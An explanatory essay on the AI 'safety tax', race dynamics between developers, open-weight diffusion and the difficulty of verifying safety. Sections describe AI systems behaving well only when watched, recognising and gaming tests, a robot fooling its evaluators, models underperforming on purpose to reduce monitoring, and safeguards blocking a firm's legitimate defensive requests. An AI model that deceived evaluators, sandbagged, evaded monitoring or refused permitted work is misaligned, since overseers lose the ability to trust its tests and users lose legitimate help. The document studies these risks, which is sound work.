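# How the relative difficulty of building dangerous and reliably safe AI decides which forms of cooperation can work

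## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, and its developers do not yet know how to guarantee that it will not. A developer that tries to rule out such a catastrophe will probably spend more money or time than one that does not. How much more is partly a technical question, but it also matters politically because companies and governments compete in this field. A precaution that delays one of them by a week calls for a different kind of cooperation from one that delays it by ten years.

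In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a deliberately mild case in which making a powerful AI safe takes about 10% more effort than building a dangerous system of the same power. He still found this alarming, because many groups might try to build such systems and some of them would skip the extra work. He called the wider predicament the deployment problem. A cautious developer close to building very powerful AI may cause a disaster itself if it hurries, but if it waits, someone less cautious may get there first. Once it has a system that is both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the runners.

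### Dangerous systems and reliably safe ones

A dangerous system is an AI that could cause a global catastrophe and is disposed to do so in some situations, whether or not its builder intended this. A reliably safe system is equally capable, but its motivations keep it from causing catastrophe, even in situations that nobody could test beforehand. A chatbot too weak to do much harm fits neither definition, and the difficulty of making it polite is weak evidence of how hard it would be to make a far stronger system safe.

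Developers can build a dangerous AI without meaning to, because they shape its dispositions through training rather than writing them by hand. Training adjusts the system over a vast number of trials to make outputs the developers like more likely and outputs they dislike less likely. When testers catch harmful behaviour, developers train against it. That may remove the harmful disposition, or it may leave a system that behaves well only where people could catch and stop it. Both systems pass the same tests. Karnofsky named this the King Lear problem, because how people treat you while you hold power over them is a poor guide to how they will treat you once they hold power over you. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave much the same reason for worry in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026.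 Some failures become apparent only when it is too late to correct them, so developers lack the quick feedback that engineers usually rely on.

Karnofsky expected that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it robustly safe, and different work. A well-meaning company with satisfied customers could therefore build a dangerous system without knowing it. Others may take the risk knowingly. Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend), lists some motives in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*: users may want higher returns, sympathise with the unsafe system's goals, or take a subsidy from someone who does. The wish for higher returns is common, and it alone is enough to make the problem serious.

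### The safety tax and its units

The safety tax is the extra money, compute, time or lost performance that a developer must accept to build a reliably safe system instead of a dangerous one of equal capability. Many authors call it the "alignment tax". *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits Christiano with popularizing the term. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, markovial describes the two ends of the scale. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so a developer must choose between a dangerous AI and no AI.

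Money pays for researchers, people who rate the system's answers, and audits. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Time is the months between having a capable system and having one that is fit to use. Lost performance is whatever the safe system does worse than its dangerous counterpart. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, put rough figures on several of these in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. The training steps took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its data and code.

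Lost performance can be turned into compute. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one in order to match its rival, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten and a single answer on the rest, the average rises by 30%. (Leike's post has 40%, which also counts the attempt the model would have made anyway.)

The tax can even be negative. On average, human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to do this kind of alignment. But the raters were judging answers to everyday requests, and their preferences are no evidence of how a much more capable system would act in a situation its makers never tested.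 The tax could therefore be low for today's products and still be high for reliably safe systems.

Safety precautions that take money or compute also tend to take time. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. A precaution that uses compute may lengthen the training run, and in a race the delay can matter more than the expense. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes between competing on performance, on cost and on date. Its example is value learning, the attempt to train the most advanced AIs to have human values, which looks good on performance and fairly good on cost but would probably arrive late. A delay is bearable if AI changes the economy gradually, but much less so if a rival is three months behind.

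The safety tax also doesn't have to fall evenly on everything a system does. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* points out that making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 10%, so a developer could reserve slow, heavily vetted AI agents for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe, such as work on the next generation of AI. The arithmetic is right, but the approach works only if someone can tell in advance which tasks those are. The post concedes that risk might be spread too widely for this. Identifying the tasks is also difficult when a system's dangerous behaviour would appear only in untested situations, since an action that looks routine may be the dangerous one.

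Another definition measures the whole tax in years. It starts with the number of years humanity would need to build AI of roughly human generality if nobody built it until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe, and divides that by the number of years it will take as things stand. If the careful path takes six years and the present one four, the ratio is 1.5, equivalent to a tax of 50%. Unlike the cost of a single project, this measure includes the time people need to become confident, even when a developer already has a safe system but can't yet show that it is safe.

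The ratio has its own weaknesses. It doesn't show how many years an agreement would have to last, since a value of 1.5 means one extra year if AI is two years off and ten if it is twenty years off. The ratio also rises when capabilities progress faster, even if making AI safe has become no harder.

### What developers pay once and what they pay for every system

The safety tax includes both the work of gaining knowledge and the precautions taken on a particular system. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* illustrates the difference with two older technologies. Once engineers had found error-correcting codes for sending messages over noisy lines, everyone else could apply them with little effort. Computer security needs continuing work, because each change in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Cotton-Barratt expects most real problems to mix the two, with a large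 piece of research at the start and a smaller effort for as long as the technology is in use.

Safety research invites free-riding because once someone publishes a method for making AI safe, rivals can use it without having paid for the research. Each developer would therefore rather that another did the work. Suppose the research costs $1 billion and is worth $300 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $2 billion by paying for it, but none would gain by paying alone. Krueger (2023) argues more generally in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety from extinction is a common good, so developers have too little incentive to invest in it. This is the milder half of the problem, because a rival that copies a safety method for free still makes the world safer, and one generous funder can be enough to get the research done.

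The cost that recurs with every system is different, because publishing a method does not cover the extra compute, longer tests or slower service that come with using it. Each developer saves by avoiding these, whatever the others do, while everybody bears the resulting risk. One developer's willingness to pay therefore does not help much, and the others need some assurance that nobody is skipping. Leike thought that companies in a highly competitive market could not afford a significant tax unless someone enforced standards on all of them, and that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for instance, launched with tighter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which saw wider use. Leike adds that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is suggestive at most.

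Developers can also use very inefficient AI systems for research, because those systems do not have to win customers. In Leike's example, the alignment work for a new generation of AI would take 1% of that generation's development cost if unrestricted AI systems did it. If the safe systems that actually do it cost 1,000% more to use, the work takes 11% of the development cost, which a developer might well accept. The reasoning fails if each generation is harder to use safely than the last, because the extra costs then compound.

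The tax also changes as AI grows more capable, so an average over the whole period can mislead. An arrangement that works in most years can still fail in the one year when nearly all new work has to go into safety. Cotton-Barratt lists what makes coordination harder, roughly in order of importance: how high the tax peaks, how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and what level the tax settles at afterwards. The world should manage fairly easily if spending on safety never has to exceed 0.1% of spending on capability, but it would need very serious coordination if safety spending had to reach a thousand times capability spending, even briefly.

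### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two responses. Developers and governments can accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce the tax, either by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding more efficient ways to align the kinds that developers already use. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* argues that each response can make up for shortfalls in the other, so better technology reduces how much society has to coordinate. Christiano saw a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but thought it pretty unlikely that it could handle a tenfold gap. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investment by 30 to 1,000 within a decade, so that a very small amount of cheating would soon matter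 a great deal. He concluded that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and that the last few per cent are not worth much worry.

Christiano and Karnofsky thus start from the same 10% but differ in how optimistic they are, mostly because they imagine the harm differently. In Christiano's simple model, an unsafe system diverts some of the resources it controls, so the damage grows with the share of the economy that runs on such systems. Mild social pressure that keeps the share small also keeps the damage small. In Karnofsky's minefield, the damage doesn't scale this way, because one careless runner is enough to cause disaster. The minefield is the better model for systems that could each cause a global catastrophe, so the number of developers able to build one matters as much as the size of the tax.

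### A tax set against a lead

Whether a developer can bear the tax without help depends on its lead, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose that the leader would need 12 months to build a dangerous system and is 3 months ahead. Its nearest rival, taking the same shortcuts, would then have a dangerous system in month 15. Suppose also that the tax consists entirely of extra development time.

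| Safety tax | Extra time | Leader's safe system ready | Compared with rival's dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | month 13.2 | 1.8 months earlier |
| 25% | 3 months | month 15 | same time |
| 50% | 6 months | month 18 | 3 months later |
| 100% | 12 months | month 24 | 9 months later |

If the tax is 10%, the leader can take the extra time needed for safety and still finish first, but if it is 100%, the leader can do so only if the rival agrees to wait or someone forces it to. The break-even tax is the lead divided by the development time, here 3/12, or 25%. The 1.8-month lead that remains after a 10% tax helps only if the leader can use that time to protect against the rival's system or persuade the rival to change course, which is the last part of Karnofsky's deployment problem.

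A larger tax also means that more developers have to join the agreement. With a 100% tax, every developer that could finish a dangerous system before month 24 has to hold back. If other developers are 6 and 9 months behind the leader, three followers have to hold back instead of one.

Shared research can do some of the work of an agreement. Let four fifths of the 100% tax be research that others have already done and published. The leader then pays only the remaining 20%, or 2.4 months, and is back inside its lead. (Openness may shorten the lead as well, if what developers publish helps followers to catch up.)

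How much lead time can go to safety depends on who is willing to use it that way. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, supposes that a leading company might have 2 to 9 months to devote to safety, that the US government might secure 1 to 3 years, and that strong international cooperation might provide about 10 years. If development takes 12 months, those periods would cover taxes of roughly 17–75%, 100–300% and 1,000%. The figures are planning assumptions, but they differ enough that even a crude estimate of the tax would narrow down who has to cooperate.

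### Two games and four kinds of arrangement

Two simple games describe why developers might fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain. In each, a developer either races, developing at full speed, or paces, deliberately holding capability back so that safety work can keep up. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at that American research institute in the 1950s. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both paced. This happens if, for example, racing against a rival that paces is worth 4, pacing together 3, racing together 1, and pacing alone 0. In the second game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. Cooperation is the best outcome for both, but a hunter who goes after the stag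 alone gets nothing. The danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If racing carries a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, the value of racing against a rival that paces falls from 4 to 2, and the value of racing together falls from 1 to 0.5. Pacing is now the best reply to a rival that paces, though racing is still the best reply to one that races. With these numbers, a developer should pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above one in three.

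Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, while *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that view. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe it as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They reason that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give a state a decisive military advantage, racing towards it invites war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. They conclude that states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include risks that build up for all sides, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

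Much of this dispute is about beliefs. In the example above, a developer that believes the chance of catastrophe is below one in four faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true chance is. Two rivals can even be playing different games, if one would pace when reassured and the other would race regardless. Formal race models add more developers and finer choices about safety.

Four broad kinds of arrangement might help. Under openness, developers share their research and safety practices. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests that this would let everyone learn which practices are frightening and stop them. Verification lets outsiders check what a developer is doing, although War on the Rocks cautions that it cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Agreed limits put a ceiling on development. For example, *An International Agreement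 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until superintelligence can be built safely. Deterrence uses the threat of sanctions, sabotage or the loss of data centres to keep developers from breaking ranks.

These forms of cooperation address different problems. Openness can spread the research part of the tax. Verification is most useful in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is doubt about the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival is pacing only makes racing more attractive, so penalties have to change the payoffs. Limits provide time when the leader's lead is too short. Proposals often combine these measures. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with published research, mutual checks and a way to destroy newly built data centres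 if the deal collapses.

### The early comparison with nuclear weapons

The question is older than the present AI industry. Some writers had wanted regulation to slow advanced AI, and others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, took up this dispute and asked how far the nuclear comparison holds. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong answered that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control.

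The gain is larger because merely developing the technology endangers everyone. A state that acquires nuclear weapons does not overwhelm rivals that have their own, and deterrence has held since 1945. An AI able to speed up research, including research on AI, could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many generations of military technology. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and gaps that long would be more than enough to produce such a lead. Development could also cause an accidental catastrophe. All of humanity would bear that risk while one party got the benefits of winning, so each state has a reason to trade safety for speed. Shulman and Armstrong had already seen that tests might not reveal the danger, because a system could appear benevolent while it was weak and do great harm once it was strong.

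AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, specialised plants. AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout every participating country. Punishment after the fact might also fail, since a state that succeeded in secret could become strong enough to ignore sanctions. AI also brings large economic benefits long before it becomes dangerous, which makes restrictions unpopular. Shulman and Armstrong did see one possible solution. Early AI systems that gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe might help to enforce safety rules on later systems. They also sketched a game in which the risk depends on the number of competitors and on how much speed a developer gains by taking risks, and later worked with Nick Bostrom on the race model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *AI arms race*.

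One of their premises is out of date. In 2011 computing hardware seemed too ordinary to track, but the most capable AI now needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Kokotajlo's plan, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

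## How hard it is to build dangerous AI, and how many could do it

As long as nearly all AI compute sits in large data centres, only a few organisations can train the most capable model of the day, and an agreement to restrain that model may need only a few members. But an AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, and every year more organisations can reach any given level. To estimate how many could build a dangerous system, one has to choose a level of capability and count the organisations that have what they need to reach it: compute, algorithms, data and skilled staff, or else a way to copy someone else's model. One can then repeat the count for later years, when reaching that level will cost less. Nobody knows which level of capability would be enough for a catastrophe, so the best evidence is how fast today's abilities have spread.

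### Training a model from scratch

Compute is the easiest requirement to measure. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a frontier training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $43 billion in three years, which very few companies could pay.

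A government could build dangerous AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that by the end of 2027 the United States could carry out a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's if it spent the same share of national income on AI as it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak. That would be about $244 billion a year. Pooling the compute that American companies already own would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now. The estimate assumes ample political support and a steady supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could interrupt.

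Although frontier models are getting more expensive to train, reaching a given level of capability is getting cheaper, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and because the tests used to compare models soon become too easy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects older estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and gets 16-fold or 60-fold depending on the averaging method. Chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar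 each year, so a tenfold reduction in compute means a nearly fifteenfold reduction in cost.

Small builders may gain less than these rates suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold in very small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If the most valuable inventions help mainly at large scale, an organisation with little compute benefits less from them. But the experiment used far less compute than any commercial model does, so the pattern may not hold at the scales relevant to dangerous AI.

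Better data may account for most of the progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments where models practise tasks. A newcomer could not match that spending, but it might get much of the benefit by generating its own data with the leaders' models.

Skilled staff are the hardest input to count. Followers need only people who can carry out known methods well, and such people are more common than those who can invent the next method. The Chinese company Moonshot announced the model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the model's success to Moonshot scaling up data, algorithms and tools of kinds that the field already understood.

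### Starting from someone else's model

Anyone who has a trained model's parameters (weights) can run the model or train it further. Some companies publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Once an open-weight model has a capability, the cost of the original training run no longer limits who can have that capability. The delay between the best closed model and an equally capable open one therefore directly measures how long a capability stays limited to a few developers.

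That delay is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average delay of four months on a different index. The true delay is somewhat longer if, as Raschka notes, companies reach these scores earlier with models they keep private.

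The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but 8–10 months on private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

Cyberattack is one of the few dangerous abilities that have been measured well. According to Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the leading open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, earlier in the year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models 4–7 months behind the frontier, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the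 unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Still, the measured lag is at the short end of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected. In May he put China 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

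Most people who download a model as large as Kimi K3 cannot run it on their own hardware, though they can rent the hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less.

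The price of running an AI model is easy to confuse with the cost of training one because both fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score by running existing models falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies charge a premium while they have no competition. The price of running a system determines how many copies someone can afford to run, and so how much harm one builder could do, but it doesn't show how many organisations could train the system.

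Publishing a model's weights can also let others undo its safety work. AISI points out that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have copies, and that users can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. Nobody has yet shown whether users could as easily reverse the deeper motivations of a reliably safe system. If they could, one developer might do all the extra work of making a system safe, publish its weights, and so let others make it dangerous with little effort.

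A developer without access to a stronger model's weights can still train a new model on its outputs, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied, with 3% of the training compute. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the White House stepped up accusations of illicit distillation against Chinese companies in July 2026 and hinted at bans and sanctions. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Because distillation requires a stronger model's outputs, a leader that keeps its best system private slows its followers down.

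Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, illustrates how much these shortcuts may matter. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined (Ho, 2026, *Keeping up with the GPTs*). If a company with a tenth of the leader's compute simply waited for the compute requirement to fall, it would need a year at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold per year, ten months at 16-fold, and just under seven months at 60-fold. Zhipu's actual lag on cyber was six to seven months. A company's total spending is only a rough stand-in for the size of its training runs, but the comparison suggests that followers catch up faster than the general trend in efficiency would allow. Distillation is an obvious possible explanation.

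### From falling costs to a number of builders

If the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a run that costs *C* today will cost *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to an illustrative run that costs $1 billion today.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
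| 2-fold | $500 million | $250 million | $125 million | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | 2 years |
| 50-fold | $20 million | $400,000 | $8,000 | 1.2 years |

The threefold row is close to the older estimates and cautious compared with current ones. The $8,000 in the bottom row is hard to believe, since much of the progress may not apply to small training runs, and a builder also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

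Suppose that five organisations can afford a $1 billion training run, and that the number who can afford it grows in proportion as its cost falls. If the cost falls threefold each year, 135 organisations could afford the run after three years. The real number would be lower, because many would lack the staff or interest, but it would still be far above five. Five developers can negotiate directly and monitor one another, but with 135, somebody has to write and enforce rules for organisations that never agreed to them. The overall risk also rises with the number of organisations. If each independently has a 1% chance of building a dangerous system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five organisations and 74% with 135.

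In 2020 the researcher Asya Bergal described a scenario in which compute becomes widely available and the safety tax is high, meaning that unsafe AI is much easier to build than safe AI. Either condition alone is easier to manage. If the tax is high but only a few organisations have enough compute to build dangerous AI, those few can agree to wait. Plentiful compute with a small tax, which is Karnofsky's 10% case, is still dangerous, but many builders may be willing to accept the tax.

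The two conditions are much worse together. Suppose a reliably safe system needs 27 times as much compute as a dangerous one, and the cost of compute falls to a third of its level each year. A developer with $1 billion can then build the dangerous system now, or wait three years and build the safe one for the same money. By then, on the assumptions above, 135 organisations could afford the dangerous system. An agreement among the original five would have to hold for three years and, by the end, also restrain the other 130.

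Governments can influence the second condition by restricting who buys chips and how large a training run may be. But a fixed ceiling on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls threefold a year, a ceiling that barely rules one out today would have to be 27 times lower in three years, unless the agreement also slowed research into better methods. A ceiling that low would also affect many harmless projects, and it wouldn't prevent the use of dangerous models whose weights were already public.

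### Whether safe systems could contain a dangerous one

The Bergal scenario is catastrophic only if a dangerous system can do its damage even when equally powerful safe systems exist. The safe systems could find and repair weak points before an attacker used them, watch for suspicious activity, and outcompete the dangerous system for money and allies. There would probably also be more of them, because the organisations with the most compute could run the most copies. If the leading developers are the careful ones, defenders also get each new ability first. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare.

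There is some evidence that defenders use such time well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a later study compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, some 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was about 40% when measured against 26 large firms from outside China, which are a closer match. Even part of that smaller gain may reflect the kind of firm Anthropic chose to give access.

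The wider evidence on cyber risk in 2026 is mixed. In early October, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited data indicating that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

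Attackers have some advantages even when defenders are equally capable. A defender has to protect every important system, while an attacker needs only one way in. Fixes take time to reach users, and a published fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A safe AI system that wrote perfect fixes would not remove this problem unless people also installed them faster.

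Attackers may not even need equally capable AI. The testing company Vals had AI models break into two simulated company networks, and Mediafax reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73% of the goals, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could try many times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with the better system. The gap was wider in the harder network, where DeepSeek met 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27. Such tests probably overstate somewhat what attackers could achieve. For example, the simulated networks that AISI uses have no human defenders who respond to an intrusion.

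Caution can also hinder defence. @IT recounts that when the AI company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it tried to use closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. The safety tax here fell on the defender during an attack. The case also shows that open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers.

The more attempts there are to cause a catastrophe, the more reliable defence has to be. If safe systems stop 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Good defence therefore reduces the risk from a given number of dangerous systems, but that number still has to be kept down.

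Some kinds of harm are also easier to contain than others. Containment is plausible for a computer break-in, because a company can often restore its systems, and for a dangerous AI that seeks influence by earning money, because it has to compete with safe ones at every step. It is much less plausible for an engineered disease, because one release might be enough and vaccines take time to make and distribute, however good the AI that designs them. Making such a weapon is far harder in practice than carrying out a software attack, and for now that difficulty gives more protection than any defensive AI does, though advanced AI could reduce it.

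This assumes that the defenders' systems are safe. Developers who mistake a dangerous system for a safe one would give it access to the networks it was supposed to protect, and running more copies would increase the danger.

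## How hard it is to build reliably safe AI, and to know that one has

An AI system can be safe enough to sell without being reliably safe. To sell it, a developer has to stop it from insulting customers, leaking their data or helping with obvious crimes. Making it reliably safe requires shaping what it would do in situations that nobody can stage beforehand, such as having a real chance to take over the computers it runs on. Finding out which kind of safety a developer has achieved is a separate task, and it may take the most work.

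Companies learn quickly what it takes to sell a product because customers complain when it misbehaves, but customers can't complain about a disposition that the product has never shown. The leader described earlier needs 12 months to build a dangerous system and is 3 months ahead of its rival. Suppose one extra month of training would make the system reliably safe, but confirming this would take another six. The safety tax is then 58% with the confirmation and 8% without it. The leader can fit the training into its lead but not the confirmation, so it has a reason to release the system without knowing whether it is safe.

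### What a passed test shows

Crash tests are a good guide to how cars perform on the road. Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, gives four reasons why safety tests may not work as well for AI. The first is the King Lear problem, that nobody can test how an AI would use power over people without giving it some. The second is named after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping for years. If developers change the training and then see less deception, the AI may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. The third is that the AI of the time was too weak to deceive anyone, so studying it was like studying human medicine in mice. The fourth is that methods which work on AI of human ability may fail on AI far beyond it. The third reason is weaker now, because current models do deceive and researchers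 can study how.

Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise American emissions tests and pass them. On the road they gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and by working out what the software did. Neither method is easy to apply to AI, because nobody should give an AI a real opportunity to seize power as a test, and the numbers inside a trained model are much harder to interpret than engine software.

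Passing safety tests is weaker evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system would often pass too. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to be reliably safe or dangerous, and a safe system would pass the tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 91%. If a dangerous system would pass 95% of the time because it can recognise the tests, a pass raises that chance only to 51%. More tests of the same sort barely help, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

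Rare failures are a problem even when the system cannot tell that it is being tested. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the system fails in less than about 0.1% of situations like those tested. A system that handles a million such situations a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and the result still applies only to situations like those tested.

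Models do recognise tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also considers that a model might underperform on purpose, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests, but its methods for measuring whether a model has noticed a test are imperfect too.

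### The dangerous valley

Partial success at safety can leave the world worse off than failure. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Even selfish developers will withhold a system that would probably ruin them. If safety work makes the system somewhat safer, releasing it becomes profitable for them, but the risk to everyone else is still too high. Society benefits from its release only if it is much safer than that.

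Let *p* be the chance that a release leads to catastrophe, *b* the benefit of releasing and *l* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Release is worthwhile when *b* is greater than *p* × *l*, that is, when *p* is below *b*/*l*. Suppose the developer would gain $10 billion and can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. It will accept any risk below 10%. Society would gain $50 billion but lose $50 trillion, so it should accept only risks below 0.1%. The valley is the range of risks between 0.1% and 10%.

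| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result | Does the developer release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 billion | −$9.95 trillion | No |
| 5% | +$5 billion | −$2.45 trillion | Yes |
| 0.05% | +$9.95 billion | +$25 billion | Yes |

If a developer would release a system at a 5% risk but not at 20%, safety work that reduces the risk from 20% to 5% and no further costs society $2.45 trillion in expectation, because it leads to the release. If a reckless developer would have released the system at 20% anyway, the same work saves society $7.5 trillion in expectation.

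The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk. Guest and colleagues note that a developer might enter the valley unwittingly, and that safety work can contribute to this by making a system look better than it is. They cite a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. They also suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft releasing its Bing chatbot in 2023 without using existing training methods that would have made it less erratic. The chatbot did little harm and alerted many people to a problem that those methods might not have solved in stronger systems.

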